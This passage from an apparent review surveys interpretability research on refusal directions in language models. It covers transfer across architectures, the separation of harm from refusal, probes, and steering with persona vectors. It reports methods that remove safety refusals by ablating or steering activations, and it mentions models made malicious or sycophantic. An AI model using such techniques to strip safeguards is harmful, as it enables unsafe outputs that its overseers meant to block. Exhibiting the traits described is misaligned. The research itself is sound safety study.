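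### From transformers to other architectures

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used both kinds of map to transfer directions from transformers to models with other architectures. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which updates a running internal state at each token instead of using attention. They also tested RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid that combines state-space layers with attention.

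The first experiment used a rotation to carry a probe for harmful prompts over to Falcon-Mamba. On easy tests, the transported probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both had an AUROC of 1.00, so those tests could not distinguish them. On the hardest category of prompts, which was held out entirely, the transported probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. Fitting the rotation on mismatched pairs, with activations from different prompts, lowered the transported probe's score to 0.33. The transfer therefore depends on how the two models represent the same prompts.

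They then ablated the rotated refusal direction in each target model. The table shows the share of replies to harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, for directions from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Target | No intervention | Transported direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
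| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result for Falcon-Mamba is convincing because ablating its own direction gave almost the same rate, 41.5%, and ablating the random direction had no effect. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because ablating a random direction accounts for more than half of the increase. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, as happened with the related RWKV model that Marshall and colleagues tested. In Zamba2, the direction had a clear effect in the state-space layers, but the small increase in the attention layers was inconclusive.

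The flexible map also worked in six transfers between transformers and state-space models. In one transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the transferred direction produced unsafe replies to 79.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 50.5% when ablating the model's own direction. A transferred direction should not normally do better than the target's own, so either the target's direction was a poor estimate or the map added something useful that did not come from the source.

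The results also depended on where in the model the researchers read the direction. They got usable directions from a single layer's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Directions from the residual stream itself mostly led to broken text when they added them, in both the state-space model and the transformers. This is surprising, since most earlier studies of transformers, starting with Arditi and colleagues, took working directions from the residual stream. Intervention strength may partly explain the difference, because the residual-stream directions did work within a narrow range of low strengths.

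Fitting a map requires the target model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which are also enough to compute the target's own difference in means. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore compared the transported direction with the target's own, using the same number of labelled prompts from the target for each, between 4 and 64. On a kind of harm absent from the data used for either method, the transported direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts and the target's own direction detected 62.8%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. The transported direction had no advantage on kinds of harm that the data included.

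### Transfer through shared reference prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare directions across models without fitting a map for each pair. They run 300 unlabelled prompts, called anchors, through every model. They then describe a direction by its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation, after subtracting the average activation. This gives a list of 300 numbers for each direction, and these lists can be compared even if the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

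The example above shows why this works. Suppose two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and therefore (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the second. (To keep the example simple, it leaves out subtracting the average.) The direction (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with the anchors in the first model. To rebuild it in the second, one weights that model's anchors by the same numbers:

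0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6)

This is the second model's own refusal direction, scaled to length 1. With real models, the reconstruction is approximate because the anchors are not perpendicular and the models are not exact rotations of each other.

For refusal and nine other contrasts, such as sentiment, Kim and Han averaged the descriptions from four models and used the average to rebuild the direction in a fifth. The descriptions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with each other, but Gemma-2's averaged only 0.19 with the others.

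They also trained a classifier on the source models' descriptions of harmful and harmless prompts and applied it to the model they had left out. Its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.97 on the first four models and 0.80 on Gemma-2.

The rebuilt direction also changed refusal in Mistral-7B. From the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition, the refusal rate rose by 22 points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Addition alone had a smaller effect. A random direction had almost no effect.

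The method needs no labelled prompts to rebuild the direction in a new model, but the experiments still seem to have relied on labels to choose the layers. Kim and Han chose each model's layer by maximising the agreement between the models' own directions, which come from labelled prompts. This may not have mattered much, because a wide range of middle layers gave similar agreement.

### Matching several layers at once

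All these methods require matching the layers of one model to the layers of another. Researchers often match them by relative depth, for example layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead train a small network that reconstructs each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers. The weights can differ from prompt to prompt.

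They trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of models, using about 1,000 general conversations. They tested the maps by converting an activation from one model to the other and checking whether the nearest real activation there came from the same prompt. Maps from smaller to larger models passed this test 81% of the time, compared with 69% when layers were matched by relative depth. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the results worse. The best maps mostly combined neighbouring source layers at a similar depth.

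Sudakov and colleagues also transferred refusal interventions. They mapped the receiving model's activations into the model whose refusal direction they had, applied the intervention there, and mapped the resulting change back. On three benchmarks, this reduced refusal more than the other alignment methods did. As in the anchor study, alignments involving a Gemma model were less accurate.

### Between base and chat models

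A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so the two are likely to use similar coordinates. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. In versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, they used a direction from the chat model to induce and remove refusal in the base model, without any map between the two. They also found that base models already refuse some harmful requests, though fewer than chat models do.

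Chat training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in these models, but in LLaMA 1 7B it appeared to add another one. LLaMA 1 7B's training text dates from before the release of ChatGPT, so newer base models may have learned to refuse partly from chatbot replies on the web.

### After further fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning can change refusal by rotating the refusal direction or by moving prompts' activations along an unchanged direction. If fine-tuning lowered the harmful mean's projection from 4.8 to 2.4 in the two-dimensional example, the average harmful prompt would no longer reach the threshold of 2.6, but the old and new directions could still have a cosine similarity of 1. Researchers would miss this change if they compared only the directions, so they also need to compare the projections.

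The experiments in earlier sections give only indirect evidence about which of these happens. Pan and colleagues found that safety training changed a small number of directions, which suggests that most of the coordinate system survives. Siu and colleagues tried to restore refusal in two fine-tuned community models and mostly failed, but this result is less informative because they used new directions from those models and did not test one from the original chat model.

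Ifebi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning that weakened a model's refusals in one language also weakened them in others, as one would expect if refusals in different languages share a mechanism.

### What the target still has to provide

The methods differ in what a researcher needs from the new language or model before using a direction there:

| Transfer | What the target must provide |
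|---|---|
| To another language in the same model | Nothing for the direction itself; a few labelled prompts to adjust the cut-off or strength |
| Between a chat model and its base model | Activations with the same coordinates, and a similar refusal mechanism |
| Rotation or flexible linear map | Activations on the same prompts as the source model, and a suitable place to read them |
| Anchors | Activations on 300 unlabelled prompts, and a choice of layer |
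| Many-to-many layer map | Activations from every layer on about 1,000 shared prompts, and a trained map in each direction |

Every method in the table also requires access to the target model's internal activations, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. Even when finding the direction requires no labels, someone still has to test it on harmful and harmless prompts in the target and judge the replies. Without this testing, the anchor method would have produced a direction in Gemma-2 with no sign that it was less reliable there.

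## Does the direction represent harm, the decision to refuse, or something else?

The usual refusal direction seems to represent the decision to refuse more than the harmfulness of a request, but it can contain both. Standard contrast sets can't separate the two because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues' filter on their validation and test prompts increases the overlap between harmful and refused prompts.

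Suppose an activation has one entry for harm and one for refusal. Harmful prompts that the model refuses have the activation (1, 1), and harmless prompts that it answers have (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). Ablating this direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and adding it turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). If later layers use only the refusal entry, ablation stops the refusals and addition causes them, even though the direction represents harm as much as refusal. To separate harm from refusal, researchers also need harmful prompts that the model answers, at (1, 0), and harmless prompts that it refuses, at (0, 1).

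### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four kinds of prompt. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. They chose these positions because chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens in between, which suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

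At each place, they located the centre of the refused harmful prompts and the centre of the answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre the other two kinds of prompt were closer to:

| Prompts | At the end of the instruction | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

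Activations group by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal just before the reply. This supports the common practice of taking refusal directions from the template tokens before the reply. Siu and colleagues also prefer these tokens because their activations contain less information about the prompt's content.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did.

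The harmfulness signal was also more robust than the refusal signal. Some disguised harmful requests weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how it represented harm. This fits the evidence that models often detect harm in requests in other languages but answer them anyway. A detector built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. It fine-tunes models to link them, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful.

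### Asking the model about harm

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test can't show that the directions differ in meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question. They described what a user wanted and asked whether the request could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. These are their examples:

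| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" when added |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" when added |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. This direction produces refusals on ordinary requests, but here it produces "Certainly", a typical start to a compliant reply. It can't simply be promoting refusal words, so it probably changes how the model represents the request.

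The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" can mean that a request is harmless or can express refusal. When the model keeps answering "No" about the cake, it may still represent the request as harmless, or the direction may be promoting the word "No" whatever the model represents. The bomb example favours the second explanation, since adding a refusal direction should not make a bomb seem harmless. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a cleaner test.

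A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised a related objection that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words that express refusal. They left open whether models have a more general concept of declining.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. It reversed none in Llama in a stricter version of the test, which used vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison. So far, the causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is good in some models and doubtful in at least one.

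### How much a low cosine shows

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction further on. This resembles the 0.1 in Llama 2. But the figure depends heavily on where one reads the refusal direction:

| Where the refusal direction comes from | Cosine similarity with the harm direction |
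|---|---|
| Later than the instruction | 0.16 |
| Inside the chain of thought | 0.49 |
| The end of the instruction, like the harm direction | 0.98 |

The three figures are not exactly comparable, because the calculations behind 0.49 and 0.98 first rescale the activations so that every entry varies by the same amount. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the 0.98 is nearly guaranteed, because both directions at that token come from overlapping groups of prompts.

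The low similarity between the two directions is also hard to interpret. A model may represent the same property along different directions at different tokens, so directions read at two tokens could be nearly perpendicular even if both represented harm. Comparing the harm directions at those two tokens would show how much of the difference comes from position. The four groups of prompts and the question about harm are better evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately, since neither relies on comparing directions across tokens.

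Angles are also hard to interpret just before the reply, because activations there vary in few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If n dimensions vary equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is n. The ratio was between 9 and 15 just before the reply in all four models studied. It was above 33 at tokens within the text in the three models for which the paper reports it.

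With so few dimensions, unrelated directions often overlap considerably. At this token in OLMo-3-7B, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with a direction for moral approval or disapproval, and 95% of random comparisons gave less than 0.41. Two random directions could easily have a cosine of 0.10, so the comparison shows only that any overlap is too small to detect. It doesn't support Reblitz-Richardson's description of the two directions as actively separated.

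### What refusal depends on in four models

Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of activations between matched requests to find out what information refusal depends on. One request might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying the whole activation from one request to the other changes the projection on the refusal direction. Copying only the part that lies along chosen directions changes it by less, and the ratio of this smaller change to the full change shows how much of the effect those directions account for.

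The chosen directions came from contrasts between morally loaded and neutral text. The table shows the results for 42 pairs in OLMo-3, for refusal and for the model's moral judgement:

| Number of moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Three moral directions carried a larger share of the effects on both moral judgement and refusal than one did. Adding more directions raised the share for moral judgement but not for refusal. Copying the harm direction alone carried 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a signal for harm and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

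This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results. The harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, so most of what distinguishes a refused request from its harmless counterpart is unidentified. The comparison between judgement and refusal is also uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The test measures a projection rather than the model's replies, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so the test provides little evidence about what makes it refuse in practice.

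The other models gave different results:

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Harm | Moral directions carry 0.24 of the effect, the harm direction 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm, but unclear how much more | Moral directions carry 0.54, the harm direction 0.38 (19 pairs) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moral content in general | Moral directions carry 0.85, the harm direction 0.59 |
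| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm | Similarity between directions only, with no copying test |

Ablation results support the contrast between OLMo-3 and Llama. Removing the refusal direction changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgements by only 0.02, but lowered Llama's from 0.75 to 0.60. Removing random directions left Llama's accuracy at about 0.75. Refusal directions can therefore be tied to different information in different models.

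The models also differed in when refusal became fixed. In Llama, this seemed to happen by about halfway through the layers, after which copying in harmless content no longer lowered the refusal signal. GPT-OSS's response could still change during its reasoning. It refused all seven harmless requests in the test when its chain of thought contained an argument that the request was harmful, and an argument that the request was harmless led it to answer six of ten that it normally refused. These samples are small, and the four models differ in too many other ways to show why the timing differs.

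### When the answer must be a letter

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to keep a question's subject the same and change the form of the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* does this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once with its four answer options and once as an open question.

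The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same questions in open form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as questions they never refused, so the open-form refusals don't come from a lack of knowledge.

The activations in Llama changed along with its behaviour. These are their average cosine similarities with the refusal direction at layer 11:

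| Prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions in open form, usually refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | about 0.035 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

The multiple-choice versions had values close to those of harmless prompts, even though they covered the same dangerous subject matter as the other versions. This suggests that the direction tracks whether the model will refuse, rather than dangerous subject matter. But the format might also make the request seem less harmful, since an exam question differs from a request for instructions. Measuring values along the harmfulness direction at the end of the question would help distinguish these explanations. In Qwen, the values for both versions were close to zero, so the evidence comes mainly from Llama.

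The instruction to answer with a single letter caused most of the change. When questions that Llama usually refused came with only the options and a sentence introducing a multiple-choice question, the probability of the refusal word "I" was 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the instruction to give only a letter lowered it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

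The researchers propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, switching off the heads that contributed most did not bring back refusal.

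This competition can explain only part of the result. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, but the low similarity with the refusal direction is already present at layer 11, and later layers cannot influence earlier ones at the same token. The instruction must therefore also weaken the refusal signal through some mechanism in earlier layers. The harm question in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also required a fixed one-word answer, which may be one reason the model answered it instead of refusing.

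### A compliant persona

Refusal can also change when researchers add a direction meant to represent something else. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. It was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.180 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.279 in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it still greatly reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts:

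| Condition | Llama: refused | Llama: incoherent or partial | Llama: complied | Qwen: refused | Qwen: incoherent or partial | Qwen: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 25.9% | 5.1% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 56.2% | 42.2% | 31.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 75.7% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 54.0% | 44.4% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 30.4% |

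In Llama, more than half of the replies became incoherent or gave only fragments of an answer, and this damage accounts for much of the fall in refusals. None of the conditions added a random vector of the same length, which would show how much damage adding any vector that large causes.

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but fails to express it, because persona acts on refusal in later layers. They argue that the persona vector can't simply be cancelling the signal, since the two directions are far from opposite. Whether it can depends on the vector's length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful mean has a projection of 4.8 and the model refuses above 2.6. A vector with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the projection by 0.18 per unit of length, so a vector just over 12 units long would stop the refusal. Reporting the projection on the refusal direction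 after adding the persona vector would show whether the vector cancels the signal.

The other experiments don't rule out cancellation either. Adding the refusal direction back in later layers raised the refusal rate to as much as 65.5% in Llama and to about its original level in Qwen, as one would expect if the persona vector had cancelled the direction. Adding it in an earlier layer, before the persona vector, did not restore refusal, which favours a later effect. But this test may have disrupted the model, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure. In Llama, one classifier labelled 98% of the resulting replies unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful content in them.

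Removing the persona direction at the same layer where it had been added brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, close to the original 97.4%. This result is limited evidence because the removal mostly cancels the addition. Removing the direction two layers later is a better test, and it shows that the layers in between had not yet turned most of the persona signal into a lasting change.

The persona direction may also overlap with refusal in meaning. Some of the questions used to compute it asked for information without warnings or caveats, so it could partly represent a willingness to answer such requests. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a strong refusal signal in the middle layers always leads to a refusal. Such interference in later layers might also help explain why stronger steering did not steadily increase refusal in the weakly aligned models that Siu and colleagues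 tested.

### Why a probe and a difference in means can disagree

So far, this comparison of harm and refusal has relied mostly on differences in means. A probe trained on the same activations can give quite a different direction. This is because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, a difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups, while a probe uses every activation to find the direction that classifies them best.

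In the two-dimensional example, the difference in means is (3, 4). Suppose that within each group the horizontal entry has a variance of 1 and the vertical entry a variance of 16. The vertical entry differs more between the groups on average, but it is a less reliable guide to any single prompt. For groups like these, the best linear classifier divides each part of the difference by its variance:

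(3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25)

This direction is 48 degrees away from (3, 4). It separates the groups by 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the difference in means, so it is the better detector.

Both directions can still change behaviour. Suppose the model refuses when the projection on (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 2.6. Adding five units of the probe's direction to the harmless mean raises its projection from −0.2 to 3.1, while adding five units of the difference in means raises it to 4.8. Both additions cause refusal, but the probe's direction has a smaller effect even though it is the better detector. Im and Li's multiple-choice test of refusal showed the same order.

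Multiplying the probe's weights by the variances recovers the difference in means, since (3 × 1, 0.25 × 16) = (3, 4). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied a general form of this correction to 150 probes trained on 25 tasks in two models. The corrected vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference in means, but only 0.23 to 0.30 with the raw weights. The raw weights also changed more when the researchers trained the probes on different questions. A probe's weights describe the difference between two groups poorly, because the probe may give weight to an entry only to cancel noise in another.

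Kazei compared refusals with wrong answers to questions that Qwen3-1.7B could not answer. The probe's direction was 63 degrees from the difference in means. The wrong answers varied most along an axis close to the difference in means, so the probe gave that axis less weight.

The probe's direction and the difference in means both promoted "as", the word that began most of the refusals. The difference in means also promoted words such as "current" and "currently", probably because all the refusals concerned recent events. A difference in means computed from harmful and harmless prompts could pick up the subject of the prompts in the same way.

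A direction's accuracy as a detector poorly predicted its effect on the model's replies. Kazei trained a second probe on activations taken just before the model's last rescaling step. It classified replies about as well as the original probe (88.9% against 89.4%), but pushing activations along its direction made only 41% of wrong answers open like refusals, compared with 92% for a push of the same size along the original. Directions chosen for their link to the output worked with smaller pushes. When the push was about 30% as long as the activation, the original probe changed 35% of openings, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature changed 91%, and a direction trained to promote the opening words changed 100%.

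Ablating a direction found by a weak probe may have no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the lower score was significantly better than chance. Ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

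### What a successful intervention leaves open

In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's activations along the direction, in place of whatever normally causes a refusal. If the intervention succeeds, it shows that later layers respond to that change, but not what normally triggers it, which components produce it, or how the model turns it into a reply.

What triggers refusal is only partly known even in OLMo-3, where the harm direction carried a third of the effect on refusal. It is also unclear how much of the refusal mechanism exists before chat training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a harmful-versus-harmless direction in the OLMo-3 base model and found that its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. This suggests that chat training builds a largely new refusal signal. However, Kissane and colleagues found that refusal directions from two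 other chat models also worked in their base models. The similarity in OLMo-3 may be low partly because Reblitz-Richardson read the base model at a template token, which has little meaning for a model without chat training.

*harmfulness directions in olmo* found that directions for harm taken from late in OLMo 3's pretraining had modest effects on the finished chat model, while those from any stage after pretraining had much stronger effects.

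Dozens of components can contribute to a behaviour that researchers can control along one direction. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how much each attention head in OLMo-3 contributed to the refusal signal at the token just before the reply. The largest contributor accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Feed-forward networks supplied 38% of everything written at that token. None of the ten leading heads simply copied a harm signal forward.

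Kazei's experiments show most clearly how the signal becomes text, although they concern unanswerable questions, not harmful requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing activations along the probe's direction made nearly all the wrong answers open with refusal words, but only 30% of the full replies were refusals. The SAE feature described earlier had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into full refusals, and a very strong push turned 87%.

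Pushing the other way stopped most of Qwen's refusals, but it usually answered those questions incorrectly. It still correctly answered at least 93% of the questions it had got right before. In this model, the direction mainly controls how a reply begins, and the information stored in the model largely determines the rest.

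## Are other behaviours encoded as directions in the same way?

Researchers have found directions that change many other behaviours, including flattery, invented facts and malice, but these directions usually work less reliably than the refusal direction. Refusal is also easier to study because researchers can build a contrast set without telling the model how to behave. A chat model already refuses nearly all prompts of one kind and almost none of another.

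### From a written description to a persona vector

Few ordinary prompts reliably produce a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so researchers usually instruct the model to show it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this approach with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the main steps:

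1. The model answers a set of questions under instructions that call for the trait, and again under instructions that call for its opposite.
2. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence.
3. The method discards replies that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. It averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then subtracts the average of one group from that of the other.

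The result is still a difference in means. The method saves a researcher from collecting labelled examples, but the description fixes the concept before the search begins. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, describes a hallucinating model as one that makes up details "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". A vector built from such replies may capture deliberate invention, which could differ from what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

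Persona vectors also differ from most refusal directions in that researchers average activations over the reply itself, rather than reading them just before it begins. A persona vector may therefore partly capture the style of the text.

### What persona vectors control

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding a vector induced the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The vectors also predicted how a model's character would shift after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may become malicious in unrelated conversations.

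Some of these directions form long before chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B checkpoints saved at different points in pretraining. Vectors for malice and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. So a low similarity between base-model and chat-model directions, such as the one Reblitz-Richardson found for refusal, doesn't show that the earlier direction has stopped working.

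In the largest survey of traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract and add vectors for 53 traits in two models. They called a trait steerable if its average score started below 70 out of 100 and rose by at least 10 points. Of the 53 traits, 28 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration had some of the largest gains.

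Most of the remaining traits were "natural", meaning that the model already showed them strongly and steering added little. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. These traits may still have directions, because the researchers only added vectors and never subtracted them. Adding a refusal direction would also seem to do little if it were tested only on harmful prompts, which the model already refuses.

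The method failed at the first step for malice in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write malicious replies and so one side of the comparison had no examples. A method that relies on the model's own examples can therefore fail for the traits that safety training suppresses most.

### When steering backfires

Average effects can hide large differences between prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published an early test of this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they strengthened the vector. In several sets, steering reduced that preference on almost half of the questions.

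Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced these letters and words in the training data.

A mean difference can point the wrong way for some of the pairs it averages. Suppose, in two dimensions, that half of the training pairs differ by (8, 9) and the other half by (−2, −1). The mean difference is (3, 4), the same vector as in the refusal example. It points in nearly the same direction as the first half's difference (a cosine similarity of 0.997) but in nearly the opposite direction to the second half's (−0.89). If the later layers respond to these differences, adding the mean will work on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others.

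*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found evidence for this explanation in 36 sets of questions. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups were well separated along their mean difference. Changing the style of the training prompts produced different vectors, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to work poorly on the same behaviours. The problem may therefore be that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours.

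### Comparing contrastive methods

In theory, the mean difference is the best vector on average, but Im and Li point out that it may still be a poor choice for individual prompts. They compared four methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, adding every vector at the same layer. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the steered model chose the target answer:

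| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier | Principal component of differences | Principal component of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 80 | 64 | 66 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 82 | 68 | 62 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 44 | 58 | 58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 64 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
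| Wealth seeking | 62 | 54 | 56 | 56 |

The mean difference ranked first for every behaviour, and it also did best when the researchers subtracted the vectors. Refusal and corrigibility scored highest, and the classifier's direction worked well only for those two.

These scores don't show how much steering changed the model, because the table has no unsteered results. Much of refusal's high score may not come from steering, since the larger Llama model that Panickssery and colleagues tested favoured the refusing answer even without it.

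The advantage of the mean difference is also less consistent in written replies. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small chat models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting the persona of a caring friend. A language model counted each reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The mean difference succeeded more often than a probe's direction in Qwen3-1.7B (19% against 11%), but slightly less often in Gemma-2-2B (22% against 23%) and Llama-3.2-3B (16% against 18%).

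### Predicting whether steering will work

The success rates in that experiment are low partly because they include results from strengths that were much too low or too high. As the strength increased, replies began to show the concept and then became incoherent. The useful range of strengths differed greatly between concepts, and for some it was very narrow.

Fan and colleagues tried to predict from the first few tokens of a reply whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. They ran the model on these tokens with and without the steering vector, compared the activations across layers, and trained a classifier on the comparisons. For mean-difference vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 score (average performance over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen in training. The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information it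 used. The classifier often mistook successful steering for steering that was too weak.

When the researchers used the classifier to rank the possible strengths and tried at most the top 20, they found a successful one nearly as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text. However, the classifier still needs the start of a steered reply at each strength, and it was trained on outcomes that a judge had labelled.

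*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts how well steering will work using a measure that needs no training. The measure relies on the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where activations are turned into token scores, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. Steering works well where the direction gives a high score to a token associated with the concept. Across five models, the measure's ranking of concepts had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. For refusal, "I" is an obvious token to use, but it is less clear which token would stand for sycophancy or hallucination.

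### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering along a direction for one behaviour can also change others. In *SteeringControl*, the first version of *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered two models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on a range of other behaviours. Scores on reasoning tests and TruthfulQA, which earlier refusal studies had mostly relied on, changed relatively little, but sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits changed more. These results are tentative because each of these social behaviours had only 110 test prompts and the judge agreed only moderately with people.

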